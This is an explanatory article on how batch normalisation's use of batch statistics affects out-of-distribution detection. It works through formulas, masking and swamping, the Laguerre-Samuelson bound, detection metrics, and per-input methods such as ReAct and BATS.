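# Batch normalisation and out-of-distribution detection: how the other inputs in a batch affect the result

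## What batch normalisation does and how outlier detectors are scored

Batch normalisation (BN) is a neural network layer that rescales the signals passing through it to give each a mean near zero and a variance near one, before a final learned adjustment. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced it in *Batch Normalization* to speed up training. In their main test, an image classifier with BN and retuned training settings matched the original network's accuracy in one-fourteenth as many training steps. By the time Wu and Johnson (2021) reviewed the layer's pitfalls in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, it was in nearly all leading convolutional networks, the standard design for images, which slides small filters across a picture.

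Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs of a kind that the model's training did not cover, such as a photograph of a car given to an animal classifier. A detector gives each input a score and flags it as an outlier if the score is high enough. Batch normalisation can take its mean and variance from the batch, the group of inputs that the network processes together. If a deployed network does this, an input's score depends partly on the other inputs in its batch.

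### The formula

At any given point inside a network, each input produces a value called an activation. Suppose a batch of m inputs produces the activations x₁ to xₘ at one such point. BN then computes, in order:

μ = (1/m) Σ xᵢ

σ² = (1/m) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²

x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

yᵢ = γ x̂ᵢ + β

Here μ and σ² are the batch statistics, the mean and variance of the current batch. The small constant ε keeps the division stable when the variance is close to zero. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β along with its other weights. Ioffe and Szegedy added them because normalisation alone could limit what a layer can express. With γ equal to the standard deviation and β equal to the mean, the layer gives back its original input. For activations of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean and variance are both 5, so the 8 becomes 3/√5, or about 1.34, before scaling and shifting.

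In a convolutional network, each filter produces a channel, a grid of activations with one value for every position in the image. BN pools these values across positions as well as across images. With m images and a grid of p by q positions, it computes a channel's mean and variance from m × p × q values, and the channel has a single γ and a single β. A batch of 32 images with a 14 by 14 grid supplies 6,272 values per channel, and one image supplies 196. Most other layers process each input in a batch separately, but BN mixes information across inputs, as Wu and Johnson stress.

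### Training mode and evaluation mode

During training, this mixing does little harm and may help. Each reshuffle of the data puts an image in a batch with different images, so its activations vary slightly from one pass to the next. Ioffe and Szegedy found that this variation improved performance on unseen images. When they shuffled the training examples more thoroughly, validation accuracy rose by about 1%.

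At test time, Ioffe and Szegedy wanted "the output to depend only on the input, deterministically". After training, they therefore averaged the means and variances of many training batches (with the usual m/(m − 1) correction for the variance) and used these fixed averages in place of μ and σ². BN then reduces to one multiplication and one addition per activation, and the other inputs in the batch no longer affect the result.

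Software libraries usually build these averages as training goes along. The rule in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm*, the implementation in a widely used deep-learning library, is

new running value = (1 − momentum) × old running value + momentum × batch value

with a default momentum of 0.1. If the running mean stands at 2.0 and the next batch has a mean of 3.0, the running mean moves to 2.1. Old batches fade: after 22 further updates, a batch carries about a tenth of the weight it had at first. (Wu and Johnson write the same rule with the momentum attached to the old value, so their 0.9 is PyTorch's 0.1.) The results are the running statistics.

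Running statistics can be wrong even for ordinary inputs, because they average over earlier versions of a network whose weights have since changed. Wu and Johnson measured the effect on ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, which they trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With training batches of 8,192 images, the running statistics gave a validation error of 52.8% at epoch 30 of 100. Recomputing the statistics from 10,000 training images, with the weights frozen, cut the error to 39.4%. By the end of training, the error was 24.0% with running statistics and 23.7% with recomputed ones. The difference remained larger in a network that computed its batch statistics from only two images at a time, where the errors were 35.5% and 32.0%. For a fully trained network with reasonably large batches, running statistics are a fair summary of the training data.

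BN layers use batch statistics in training mode and running statistics in evaluation mode. Deployed networks usually run in evaluation mode, but an engineer can run one in training mode, by design or by oversight. In PyTorch, a layer in training mode also updates its running statistics by default, so a batch of test inputs changes the stored averages. A PyTorch layer configured not to keep running statistics uses batch statistics in both modes, so evaluation mode alone does not guarantee that each input's result is independent of the other inputs in the batch.

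### Two kinds of shift

An input can differ from the training data in two ways that call for opposite responses. Covariate shift changes how inputs look while the classes stay the same, as with blur, noise or a different scanner. Semantic shift introduces inputs from classes that the model never learned. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. In its driving examples, a bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that never learned bicycles, while night-time is a covariate shift because the categories remain familiar.

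If X is the input and Y its label, covariate shift means that P(X) changes while P(Y | X) does not. Semantic shift is a change in P(Y), and *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) adds the necessary condition that new classes appear. Without that condition, a test set with more cats and fewer dogs than the training set would count as semantic shift, even though every image in it belongs to a known class.

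Most benchmarks count an image as out of distribution only if it shows something outside the training classes, which is called semantic shift. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out that a blurry dog is still a dog, so a good system should accept the image and classify it correctly. Their benchmark also divides outliers into near ones, which are harder to detect, and far ones. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the near outliers include CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other objects. The far outliers include handwritten digits, which differ in style as well as in class.

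Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) argue in *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical-imaging benchmarks, that detectors should also be tested on whether they can detect covariate-shifted images, since hospitals often lack the data to make a model robust to them. One of their tests uses brain scans from a scanner model they excluded from training. If the classifier is unreliable on such scans, flagging them is safer even though the diagnoses are familiar. Whether detectors should flag covariate shift matters for BN because covariate shift and unfamiliar classes can both change a channel's mean and variance, and the size of the change does not show which caused it.

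### Two common scores

Zhang and colleagues write a detector as a score S(x) and a threshold: flag x as an outlier if S(x) is at or above the threshold, and otherwise accept it. Many scores need nothing beyond an ordinary trained classifier. Its last layer produces one number per known class, the logits f₁(x) to f_K(x), and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

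The maximum softmax probability is the largest of the class probabilities p_k(x), and is taken as the classifier's confidence in its predicted class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed treating low confidence as a sign of an outlier, so the outlier score is −max p_k(x). Humblot-Renaux and colleagues still described it as a widely used baseline in 2025. However, confidence can be high even on meaningless inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

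Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score instead:

E(x) = −T log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

The temperature T is usually 1. Large logits make the energy strongly negative, and training tends to produce large logits for familiar inputs, so a higher energy suggests an outlier. The energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. For example, if three classes have logits 10, 5 and 5, subtracting 5 from each leaves the maximum softmax probability at 0.987 but raises the energy from −10.01 to −5.01. Liu and colleagues show the same pattern in two real images. A CIFAR-10 classifier gave a known object a confidence of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

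The sign of the energy is easy to get wrong. Liu and colleagues plot negative energy so that familiar inputs score higher. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, gives the formula above but describes outliers as having lower energy, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found.

### AUROC and FPR95

Most comparisons of detectors use two measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random in-distribution input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of outliers that a detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

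Suppose 20 in-distribution inputs have outlier scores equal to the whole numbers from 1 to 20, and five outliers score 3.5, 17.5, 22, 25 and 30. Pairing each outlier with each in-distribution input gives 100 pairs. The outlier at 3.5 scores higher than three in-distribution inputs, the one at 17.5 scores higher than 17, and the other three score higher than all 20. The outlier therefore scores higher in 80 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 80%. A threshold of 19.5 accepts 19 of the 20 in-distribution inputs, or 95%. Two of the five outliers also fall below it, so FPR95 is 40%.

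AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel could therefore report an AUROC of 90% for the digit classifier that was 91% confident on noise, because most real digits got even higher confidence. AUROC also doesn't account for how rare outliers are. Among 10,000 inputs with ten outliers, the threshold in the example would catch about six of the ten and raise about 500 false alarms. Changing the number of outliers in a test set doesn't change the expected AUROC if each input keeps its score, but with batch statistics the scores may change.

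FPR95 and AUROC can rank the same detection scores differently. On a CIFAR-10 classifier and six sets of outliers, Liu and colleagues found that replacing softmax with energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On images of textures, energy was better by FPR95 (52.8% against 59.3%) but worse by AUROC (85.2% against 88.5%). Zhang and colleagues later compared the two scores on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, and found that energy raised AUROC from 85.2% to 89.5% on far outliers but made almost no difference on near ones (75.9% against 76.0% for softmax). A claim that some treatment of BN helps detection is therefore incomplete without the score, the measure and the type of outlier.

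FPR95 stands for the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, so its meaning also depends on which class the researchers call positive. Liu and colleagues call in-distribution inputs positive, which gives the definition above. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) calls outliers positive, so its FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of outliers. In the example, catching 95% of five outliers means catching all five. The threshold has to drop to 3.5, where 17 of the 20 normal inputs raise an alarm, so FPR95 is 85% instead of the 40% under Liu and colleagues' definition.

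The choice of positive class differs even between successive versions of one benchmark. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) made in-distribution inputs positive in *OpenOOD*, and version 1.5 made outliers positive. Gutbrod and colleagues call outliers positive but still use the in-distribution data to set the FPR95 threshold. AUROC is safer to compare across papers because it stays the same when the classes are swapped and the sign of the score is reversed.

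### Three positions on the test batch

Researchers have taken three positions on how a network with BN, or a replacement for it, should treat the other inputs in a test batch. The first is to judge each input on its own, as Ioffe and Szegedy intended, using running statistics or a layer that normalises within a single input. The second is to adapt to the test batch, using its statistics to help the classifier cope with covariate shift. Ioffe and Szegedy also raised this possibility when they suggested recomputing the means and variances for new data. The third is to use the batch as evidence, so that how an input behaves alongside the others helps to decide whether it is an outlier.

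## How the rest of a batch changes the result for one input

A network with BN can assign the same image to different classes in different batches, even though its weights stay the same. Suppose a channel has one activation per image, and a rule then assigns outputs above 0 to class A and outputs below 0 to class B. For simplicity, let γ = 1 and β = 0 and ignore ε. If an image with an activation of 1 is in a batch with activations 1, −1, 1 and −1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so BN leaves the 1 unchanged and the image goes to class A. If the same image is in a batch with activations 1, 3, 1 and 3, the standard deviation is still 1 but the mean is 2, so BN turns the 1 into −1 and the image goes to class B.

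In this example, the class depends only on whether the image's activation is above or below the batch mean, so one unusual input elsewhere in the batch can change the class. If an 11 replaces one of the −1s in the first batch, the mean rises to 3 and the standard deviation to 4.7, and the image's output drops from 1 to −0.43. In evaluation mode, with a running mean of 0 and a running standard deviation of 1, the output would be 1 in all three batches.

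Wu and Johnson state, as an inequality, that normalising two batches together gives different outputs from normalising each separately. Irpan, a deep-learning practitioner, found the difference by accident after building two versions of the same classifier for two datasets. One version merged the datasets into a single batch, and the other processed a batch from each through shared weights. The second version was consistently 2% less accurate. During training it had normalised each dataset by its own statistics, but its running statistics settled at the average of the two, which did not suit either dataset.

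### In-distribution inputs and outliers in one batch

Suppose the activations of in-distribution inputs follow N(0, 1), a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Outliers follow N(m, 1), where m is now the outliers' mean and not the batch size. If a share r of a large batch consists of outliers, the batch mean is

μ = (1 − r) × 0 + r × m = rm

The variance is the spread within each group, which is 1, plus the spread between the centres of the two groups:

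σ² = 1 + (1 − r)(0 − rm)² + r(m − rm)² = 1 + r(1 − r)m²

After BN, the outliers are centred at (1 − r)m/σ and the in-distribution inputs at −rm/σ. With m = 6, running statistics would always put the outliers at 6 and the in-distribution inputs at 0. Batch statistics give:

| Outlier share r | Batch mean | Batch standard deviation | Centre of outliers after BN | Centre of in-distribution inputs after BN |
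|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 1.16 | 5.10 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.06 | 2.62 | −0.29 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.16 | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| 0.9 | 5.4 | 2.06 | 0.29 | −2.62 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | none in the batch |

The two groups' distances from zero are in the ratio (1 − r) to r, so the larger group is always closer to zero. If later layers treat values near zero as typical, they will treat whichever group is larger as typical. A batch made only of outliers looks the same in this channel as a batch made only of in-distribution inputs.

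Suppose a detector flags any value more than 2 from zero. If outliers make up 1% of the batch, it catches nearly all of them. It catches 90% of them if they make up 10% of the batch, and fewer than 0.1% if they make up 50%. If they make up 90%, it flags 90% of the in-distribution inputs and almost none of the outliers.

Statisticians call these two failures masking and swamping. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) explains that masking happens when outliers distort a fitted model so much that it no longer reveals them. Swamping happens when good data points appear to be outliers. The paper recommends estimates that a minority of bad values cannot shift far, such as the median instead of the mean. But the median needs most of the data to be clean, so it would not help in the last two rows of the table.

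BN keeps the order of the values in a channel, because it subtracts the same number from all of them and divides them all by the same positive number. In every mixed batch in the table, the outliers remain above the in-distribution inputs, and the gap between the centres is still six times the spread within each group. A score that ranked the inputs of one batch by this channel's value would have an AUROC of almost 100% at any outlier share. The AUROC of a score based on distance from zero would fall to 50% at r = 0.5 and to nearly 0% at r = 0.9. The harm therefore depends on what the later layers and the score do with the shifted values, and on whether the detector compares inputs from different batches. Real detectors combine many channels, so the effect of the outlier share on them has to be measured.

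### The limit set by batch size

When BN uses batch statistics, there is a limit to how far from zero an input's normalised value can be, however extreme the input is. No value in a set of n can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean, if the standard deviation uses the divisor n, as BN's does. This result is usually named after the economist Paul Samuelson, who published it in 1968. Jensen (1999), in *The Laguerre-Samuelson Inequality with Extensions and Applications in Statistics and Matrix Theory*, traces it to an 1880 theorem by Edmond Laguerre about the roots of polynomials.

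The proof is short. Let one value differ from the mean by d. All deviations sum to zero, so the other n − 1 deviations sum to −d. Their squares add up to the least when they are all equal, and that least total is d²/(n − 1). Therefore

nσ² ≥ d² + d²/(n − 1) = d² × n/(n − 1)

which gives |d| ≤ σ√(n − 1). A value reaches the limit only when all the others are equal.

The limit is 1.73 for n = 4 and 3.87 for n = 16. With n = 2, the outputs are −1 and +1 whether the activations are 3 and 4 or 3 and 4,000. With n = 1, the output is always 0. Irpan encountered this case in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. The network received one state of its environment at a time while in training mode, so BN turned every input into zeros. The mistake took days to find because reinforcement learning results vary so much even without one.

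Rousseeuw and Hubert give an example with five measurements of a length, one of which has a misplaced decimal point: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 63.1 and 6.28. The error pulls the mean up to 17.65 and the standard deviation to 25.41, so the wrong value is only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean. A common rule that flags values beyond 2.5 standard deviations would miss it. They divide by n − 1 when computing the variance, so no value among five can be more than 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, however large the error. Dividing by n would raise this limit to 2. When they instead measured distance from the median and divided it by a robust measure of spread, the result for the wrong value was 1,277.5.

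Several outliers together face a tighter limit. Jensen gives a bound on the k-th largest of n values: it is at most √((n − k)/k) standard deviations above the mean. If k of the n values are outliers on the same side, then r = k/n and the bound becomes

√((1 − r)/r)

This bound is 3 for an outlier share of 0.1, 1 for 0.5, and 0.33 for 0.9. In the table, outliers with m = 6 and r = 0.5 are already at 0.95, so moving them a hundred times further away would add only 0.05. Strictly, the bound applies to the least extreme of the k outliers, so one of them can exceed it if the others are closer in.

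Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, found the limit in data from more than 600,000 disk drives. Backup systems held the drives in groups of 14, and the researchers scored each drive by how much busier it was than the rest of its group. The scores stopped at 3.474, which is the highest possible score among 14 values with the divisor n − 1, though the team that supplied the data had suspected a physical constraint. By Chamness and Traylor's formula for k equal outliers, two equally overloaded drives can score at most 2.36 and three at most 1.85. Each group could survive two failures but not three, so the most serious problems were the hardest to detect from the scores. A larger sample raises the limit if the number of outliers stays the same. For five equal outliers to reach a score of 4, the formula requires 86 values (the paper's worked example mistakenly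 says 55). If the number of outliers grows in proportion to the sample, the limit hardly changes.

### What pooling over positions changes

In a convolutional layer, n is the number of positions across all the images in the batch. Four images with a 14 by 14 grid give 784 values per channel, which raises the limit from 1.73 to 28. A single image still gives 196 values per channel, so its activations don't all become zero.

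This extra room is useful only for features that occupy a small part of an image. If one of four images has an extreme activation at a single position, the outlier is 1 of 784 values and can stand out clearly. If the whole image is unusual, as when a different scanner changes every position, a quarter of the values are outliers and the limit is again √3, or 1.73. More generally, with N images in the batch, the average of one image's normalised values over all positions can never be more than √(N − 1) from zero, because image averages vary no more than the individual values do.

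Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization*, proved the √(n − 1) limit for BN and checked it in the last BN layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has a 4 by 4 grid. When each channel's statistics came from 32 values (two images), the lowest possible normalised value was −5.57 and the lowest they observed in training was −5.30. With many more values per channel, the network is unlikely to come near the limit. In evaluation mode there is no limit, because an input no longer contributes to the mean and variance that normalise it, and some test values fell outside the training-mode range. Switching a network to training mode at test time therefore removes the largest values a detector could otherwise have used.

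### From one layer to the next

BN usually comes just before a nonlinear function, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0 and leaves positive ones alone. ReLU can therefore erase distinctions that BN alone would have kept. With m = 6 and r = 0.9, practically every in-distribution value is negative after BN. ReLU sets those values to 0, so this channel no longer distinguishes those inputs for later layers. With running statistics, about half of the in-distribution values would have passed through.

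The next layer combines the altered channels into new ones, which its BN layer then normalises using their mean and variance over the batch. The other inputs in the batch therefore affect one input's activation at this second BN layer in two ways, by changing the values that reach the layer and by helping to set its mean and variance. The same happens at every later BN layer. Later layers can amplify a small early change in one channel or partly cancel it, so the arithmetic for a single channel does not predict the final score.

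Such differences accumulated when Wu and Johnson recomputed the running statistics of their ResNet-50 networks using groups of training images of different sizes. The grouping makes no difference in the first BN layer, because the means and variances of the groups combine exactly into those of the whole set. Deeper layers receive activations that earlier layers have normalised group by group, so their statistics depend on the grouping. For the network trained with BN over two images at a time, the validation error was 34.4% with statistics from groups of two, 32.3% with groups of ten, and 32.0%, the figure given earlier, with groups of 100 or more. The validation images were always normalised by fixed statistics, so the 2.4-point difference came entirely from how the training images were grouped.

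### Equal means and variances do not make distributions equal

Ioffe and Szegedy note that each normalised activation has an expected value of 0 and a variance of 1 only if all the inputs in a batch come from the same distribution. In a mixed batch, the outputs together still have mean 0 and variance 1, but the separate groups do not. With m = 6 and r = 0.5, the outliers have mean 0.95 and variance 0.1.

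Two pure batches can have the same mean and variance in every channel and still differ in other ways. For example, a channel's normalised values might be −1 and +1 equally often in one batch, while in the other three-quarters are 0, one-eighth are −2 and one-eighth are +2. Both batches have mean 0 and variance 1, but after ReLU the first has a mean of 0.5 and the second a mean of 0.25, so the next layer receives different inputs. This difference could not arise if both distributions were Gaussian, because a Gaussian is fully determined by its mean and variance. Ioffe and Szegedy put BN before the nonlinear function partly because they expected activations there to be closer to Gaussian.

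Batches can also differ in how their channels vary together, and BN does not remove this difference because it normalises each channel separately. For example, two channels might always be both +1 or both −1 in one batch, and always have opposite signs in another. Each channel has mean 0 and variance 1 in both batches, but a filter in the next layer that adds the two channels gives +2 or −2 in the first batch and always 0 in the second. Ioffe and Szegedy considered normalising the channels jointly, but this required a lot of computation, and a batch usually has too few images to estimate how all the activations vary together.

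A batch made only of outliers can therefore have the same mean and variance as the training data in every channel of one layer and still produce unusual outputs in later layers. How often this happens depends on the network and the outliers.

### Extreme activations in trained networks

The mixture example assumes that each group has a Gaussian distribution, but real channels also produce rare, very large activations for ordinary images. In *Filtered Batch Normalization*, Horváth and Al-afandi (2020) ran VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The network was in evaluation mode, so the √(n − 1) limit did not apply. Every layer produced some activations more than 7 standard deviations from the mean, which a Gaussian distribution would produce about once in 390 billion values. In the last layers, some were 140 standard deviations away.

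They then picked one channel at random from the last convolutional layer. Its activation exceeded 14 standard deviations in 51 of the 50,000 images, and all 51 showed people with masks. In the VGG-19 network, other channels responded just as strongly to trilobites and isopods, or to guitars and banjos. These are in-distribution images, so an extreme activation in one channel does not by itself indicate an outlier.

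With random batches of 16, about one batch in 61 would contain one of the 51 images. Horváth and Al-afandi conclude that such a batch has a distorted mean and variance, which BN also applies to the other 15 images. The size of the distortion depends on how many positions respond. This layer has a 14 by 14 grid, so 16 images supply 3,136 values per channel. If the rest have variance 1, a single value at 14 raises the variance only to about 1.06, but 20 such values raise it to about 2.2. Horváth and Al-afandi counted images, not positions, so their figure measures how often extreme values occur but not how much they usually distort the mean and variance. But the layer has 512 channels, and if most are equally selective, nearly every batch contains an extreme value in at least one of them.

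The distortion can be much greater in a layer with only one value per image. Suppose one of 16 images has an activation of −140 and the others follow N(0, 1). Normalising with batch statistics changes the −140 to −3.87, while the other 15 values cluster around 0.26 with a spread of only 0.03. The outlier looks far less extreme, and the differences between the other images almost disappear.

Horváth and Al-afandi's remedy is to compute the statistics twice. The first pass normalises the values as usual and finds those beyond a cutoff. The second recomputes the mean and variance without them, then uses the new statistics to normalise all the values, including the extreme ones. They tested this by training the image classifier AlexNet on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. At each step they also computed the statistics from a random 16 of the 128 images. Filtering brought the mean and variance of the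 16 closer to those of the full 128. When they trained VGG-16 on ImageNet in batches of 16, accuracy was 69% with ordinary BN, 73% with a cutoff of 2 and 74% with a cutoff of 4. These gains suggest that extreme activations harm training, but the experiments did not test outlier detection.

Batch size also limits what the filter can remove. In a set of 16 values, none can be more than 3.87 standard deviations from the mean, so a cutoff of 4 removes nothing in a layer with one value per image. VGG-16 ends with such layers, so any benefit from that cutoff must have come from the convolutional layers. The filter also works only when extreme values are rare. With m = 6 and r = 0.9, a cutoff of 2 would discard about 90% of the in-distribution values and keep nearly all the outliers.

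## The case for judging each input on its own

A detector that judges each input on its own computes a score S(x) from the input x and values fixed before deployment. If it uses batch statistics, the score becomes S(x, B), where B is the rest of the batch. Ioffe and Szegedy called dependence on the batch "neither necessary nor desirable during inference", and there are good practical reasons to agree.

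Judging each input on its own makes results easier to repeat. If a hospital's classifier rejects a scan, an engineer can investigate by running that scan again. With batch statistics, the engineer would also need the other scans in the batch, because one of them might have caused the rejection. Patients can also arrive one at a time, and a detector that needs a batch must then wait for more patients or use old scans. In a shared online service, a batch can contain requests from unrelated users, so one person's unusual upload could change another person's result.

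Judging each input on its own also makes it easier to choose a threshold that still works in deployment. An engineer might choose a threshold that accepts 95% of the in-distribution inputs in a validation set. That rate carries over to deployment only if in-distribution scores have the same distribution there. For S(x), which depends only on the input, this holds if the in-distribution inputs are similar to those in the validation set. For S(x, B), which also depends on the batch, the batches must also be similar in size and mix of inputs.

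A score that doesn't depend on the batch can still be wrong, since a detector can accept the same outlier with the same high confidence every time. The case for judging each input on its own therefore depends on how well a network can recognise an outlier without other test inputs to compare it with. Running statistics and normalisation within one input both remove the effect of the other test inputs, but with either method some outliers still look like familiar inputs.

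### How running statistics can cause overconfidence

Sun, Guo and Li (2021) argued in *ReAct* that running statistics contribute to overconfidence on outliers. These statistics describe the training data, but BN applies them to every test input, including inputs they do not fit. In the earlier example with m = 6, normalising with running statistics gives the outliers a value of 6, which ReLU passes on. A few values this large can give one class a very large logit, which makes the outlier look in-distribution on both the softmax and energy scores.

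Sun and colleagues looked for this pattern in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They recorded the activations in the penultimate layer, which the final layer turns into logits. The average activation was nearly the same in every unit for ImageNet photographs, but for photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist it varied widely between units and had sharp positive peaks. The pattern disappeared when they normalised outliers by the outliers' own statistics, but they rejected this remedy because it requires a batch of known outliers.

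### Capping the activations

Their remedy, also called ReAct (for "rectified activations"), works on one input at a time and needs no retraining. Before deployment, an engineer runs in-distribution images through the network, collects the penultimate activations and finds their 90th percentile, c. For each test input with penultimate activations h₁ to h_m, the detector then computes

h̄ⱼ = min(hⱼ, c)

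f = Wᵀh̄ + b

where W and b are the weights and biases of the network's existing final layer, and f holds the new logits. The last step is to compute an ordinary score, usually the energy, from f.

Suppose a class's logit is twice the sum of four activations. A normal input with activations 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 gets a logit of 6.8. An outlier with activations 0.1, 0.2, 3.5 and 0.1 gets 7.8, so it looks more familiar than the normal input. If each activation is capped at 1, the normal input's logit stays at 6.8 and the outlier's falls to 2.8.

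Sun and colleagues tested the cap on the ResNet-50 with four sets of outliers: iNaturalist, two collections of scenes (SUN and Places) and a collection of textures. They removed categories that overlap with ImageNet's. The cap lowered the energy score's average FPR95 from 58.41% to 31.43% and raised its average AUROC from 86.17% to 92.95%. FPR95 fell most on iNaturalist, from 55.72% to 20.38%, and least on textures, from 53.72% to 47.30%.

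The choice of percentile matters a great deal:

| Percentile | Cap c | FPR95 | AUROC | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | none | 58.41% | 86.17% | 75.08% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57% | 90.45% | 75.12% |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39% | 92.39% | 74.76% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43% | 92.95% | 73.75% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51% | 89.54% | 71.93% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62% | 74.14% | 67.14% |

At the 65th percentile the detector is much worse than with no cap, because the cap removes much of what distinguishes normal inputs. Sun and colleagues chose the percentile using images of random noise as stand-in outliers, so they did not tune it on the test sets. Capping at the 90th percentile lowers classification accuracy by 1.3 points. A system can avoid this loss by using the capped activations only to decide whether to accept an input, and the original ones to classify it.

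The gain also depends on the score and the dataset. On ImageNet, the cap only lowered the FPR95 of the maximum softmax probability from 66.95% to 58.28%. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, it only lowered the FPR95 of the energy score from 35.60% to 32.91%.

### Why a cap can help

A cap lowers everyone's activations, so it helps only if it lowers those of outliers more. Sun and colleagues show when this happens by modelling a normal activation as max(0, Z), where Z follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The cap then reduces the average activation by

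σφ(a) − (c − μ)(1 − Φ(a)), with a = (c − μ)/σ

where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. With μ = 0.5 and c = 1, the reduction is 0.042 for σ = 0.5 and 0.198 for σ = 1. Doubling the spread makes the reduction almost five times as large.

For outliers, they use a skewed version of the Gaussian with a longer tail on the right. Keeping σ at 0.5 and setting the skewness parameter to −0.4, which lengthens the right tail, gives a reduction of 0.137, more than three times the normal one. So if outliers have more variable and more skewed activations, the cap lowers their logits more. (The step from activations to logits also assumes that the weights of each class add up to a positive number, which is sufficient but not necessary.)

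The argument assumes the skewness. Sun and colleagues measured it in all four sets of outliers but did not establish its cause. How widely the cap works therefore depends on whether outliers for other networks and datasets have the same skewness.

### A separate limit for each channel

ReAct uses one cap for the whole layer, although an activation of 2 may be ordinary in one channel and extreme in another. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method called BATS (Batch Normalization Assisted Typical Set Estimation), which takes a separate limit for each channel from the BN layer.

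In evaluation mode, BN's outputs for training data have a mean of about β and a standard deviation of about γ, if γ is positive. (Zhu and colleagues write μ and σ for these learned parameters.) BATS therefore takes the range from β − λγ to β + λγ as typical, where the engineer chooses λ, and moves any output y outside the range to the nearer end:

ȳ = min(max(y, β − λγ), β + λγ)

ReLU and the rest of the network follow as usual. For example, with β = 0.2, γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the typical range is −0.3 to 0.7. BN would normally output 3.2 for an input six running standard deviations above the running mean, and BATS reduces this to 0.7. The lower end of the range has no effect in this channel, because ReLU turns negative values into 0.

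A smaller λ removes more of the extreme values but also distorts more of the ordinary ones. Zhu and colleagues calculate both effects for Gaussian activations. At λ = 1, the variance of the BN outputs falls to 52% of its original value, and the average after ReLU falls by 0.083γ. At λ = 2, 92% of the variance remains and the average falls by only 0.008γ. As λ grows, BATS approaches the ordinary energy score.

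The BATS experiments used the same four sets of outliers as Sun and colleagues with a standard pre-trained ResNet-50, and scored one input at a time. BATS had an average FPR95 of 27.11% and an AUROC of 94.28%. ReAct, rerun in the same experiments, had 32.22% and 92.95%, close to its original result. Most of the advantage came from textures, where FPR95 was 38.90% for BATS and 51.31% for ReAct. The two were nearly level on Places. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, BATS also had a better average than the plain energy score, but was slightly worse on outliers from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs (17.75% against 15.18%).

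Zhu and colleagues also varied which of the four blocks of the ResNet-50 they limited. FPR95 was 58.16% with no limits, 59.08% with limits after the first block only, 27.11% after the last block only, and 26.12% after all four. Nearly all of the benefit came from limiting the last block, although mismatched statistics can occur in every BN layer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that early layers respond to edges, lines and colours, which normal images and outliers share. Sun and colleagues likewise found ReAct most effective in the penultimate layer.

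### Running statistics as a reference

A detector can use the same mismatch that causes overconfidence. If an input produces activations far from the running statistics, the detector can measure that distance and treat it as evidence that the input is out-of-distribution. Normalising a batch of outliers by its own statistics would remove much of this evidence.

Chen, Qu and colleagues (2023) used running statistics in this way when the training data are no longer available, in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples via Class-Conditional Impressions Reappearing*. Their method starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until the network assigns it to a chosen class and the mean and variance of its activations in each layer are close to the running values. They made 2,500 such images for each CIFAR-10 class and recorded the average activations in each layer. To compute a test image's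 outlier score, they measured how far its activations in each layer were from the averages for its predicted class, then took a weighted sum over the layers.

On seven sets of outliers, this gave an average AUROC of 97.48% and an average FPR95 of 13.85%, compared with 94.78% and 28.79% for the energy score. The near outliers from CIFAR-100 were still hard to detect, with an FPR95 of 41.09%. The synthetic images worked better as a reference than the running averages alone. This is unsurprising, since running averages combine all the classes, and an image of a horse can have activations close to the overall average but far from the average for horses.

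### Letting an input count towards its own statistics

In evaluation mode, an image does not contribute to the mean and variance that normalise it. Summers and Dinneen proposed a compromise that restores this contribution without bringing in the rest of the test batch. For each channel, they compute

μ = αE[x] + (1 − α)m₁

σ² = αE[x²] + (1 − α)m₂ − μ²

Here E[x] and E[x²] are averages over the positions in the current image, and m₁ and m₂ are running averages of x and x² from training. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary evaluation mode, while setting α = 1 normalises each image entirely by its own statistics.

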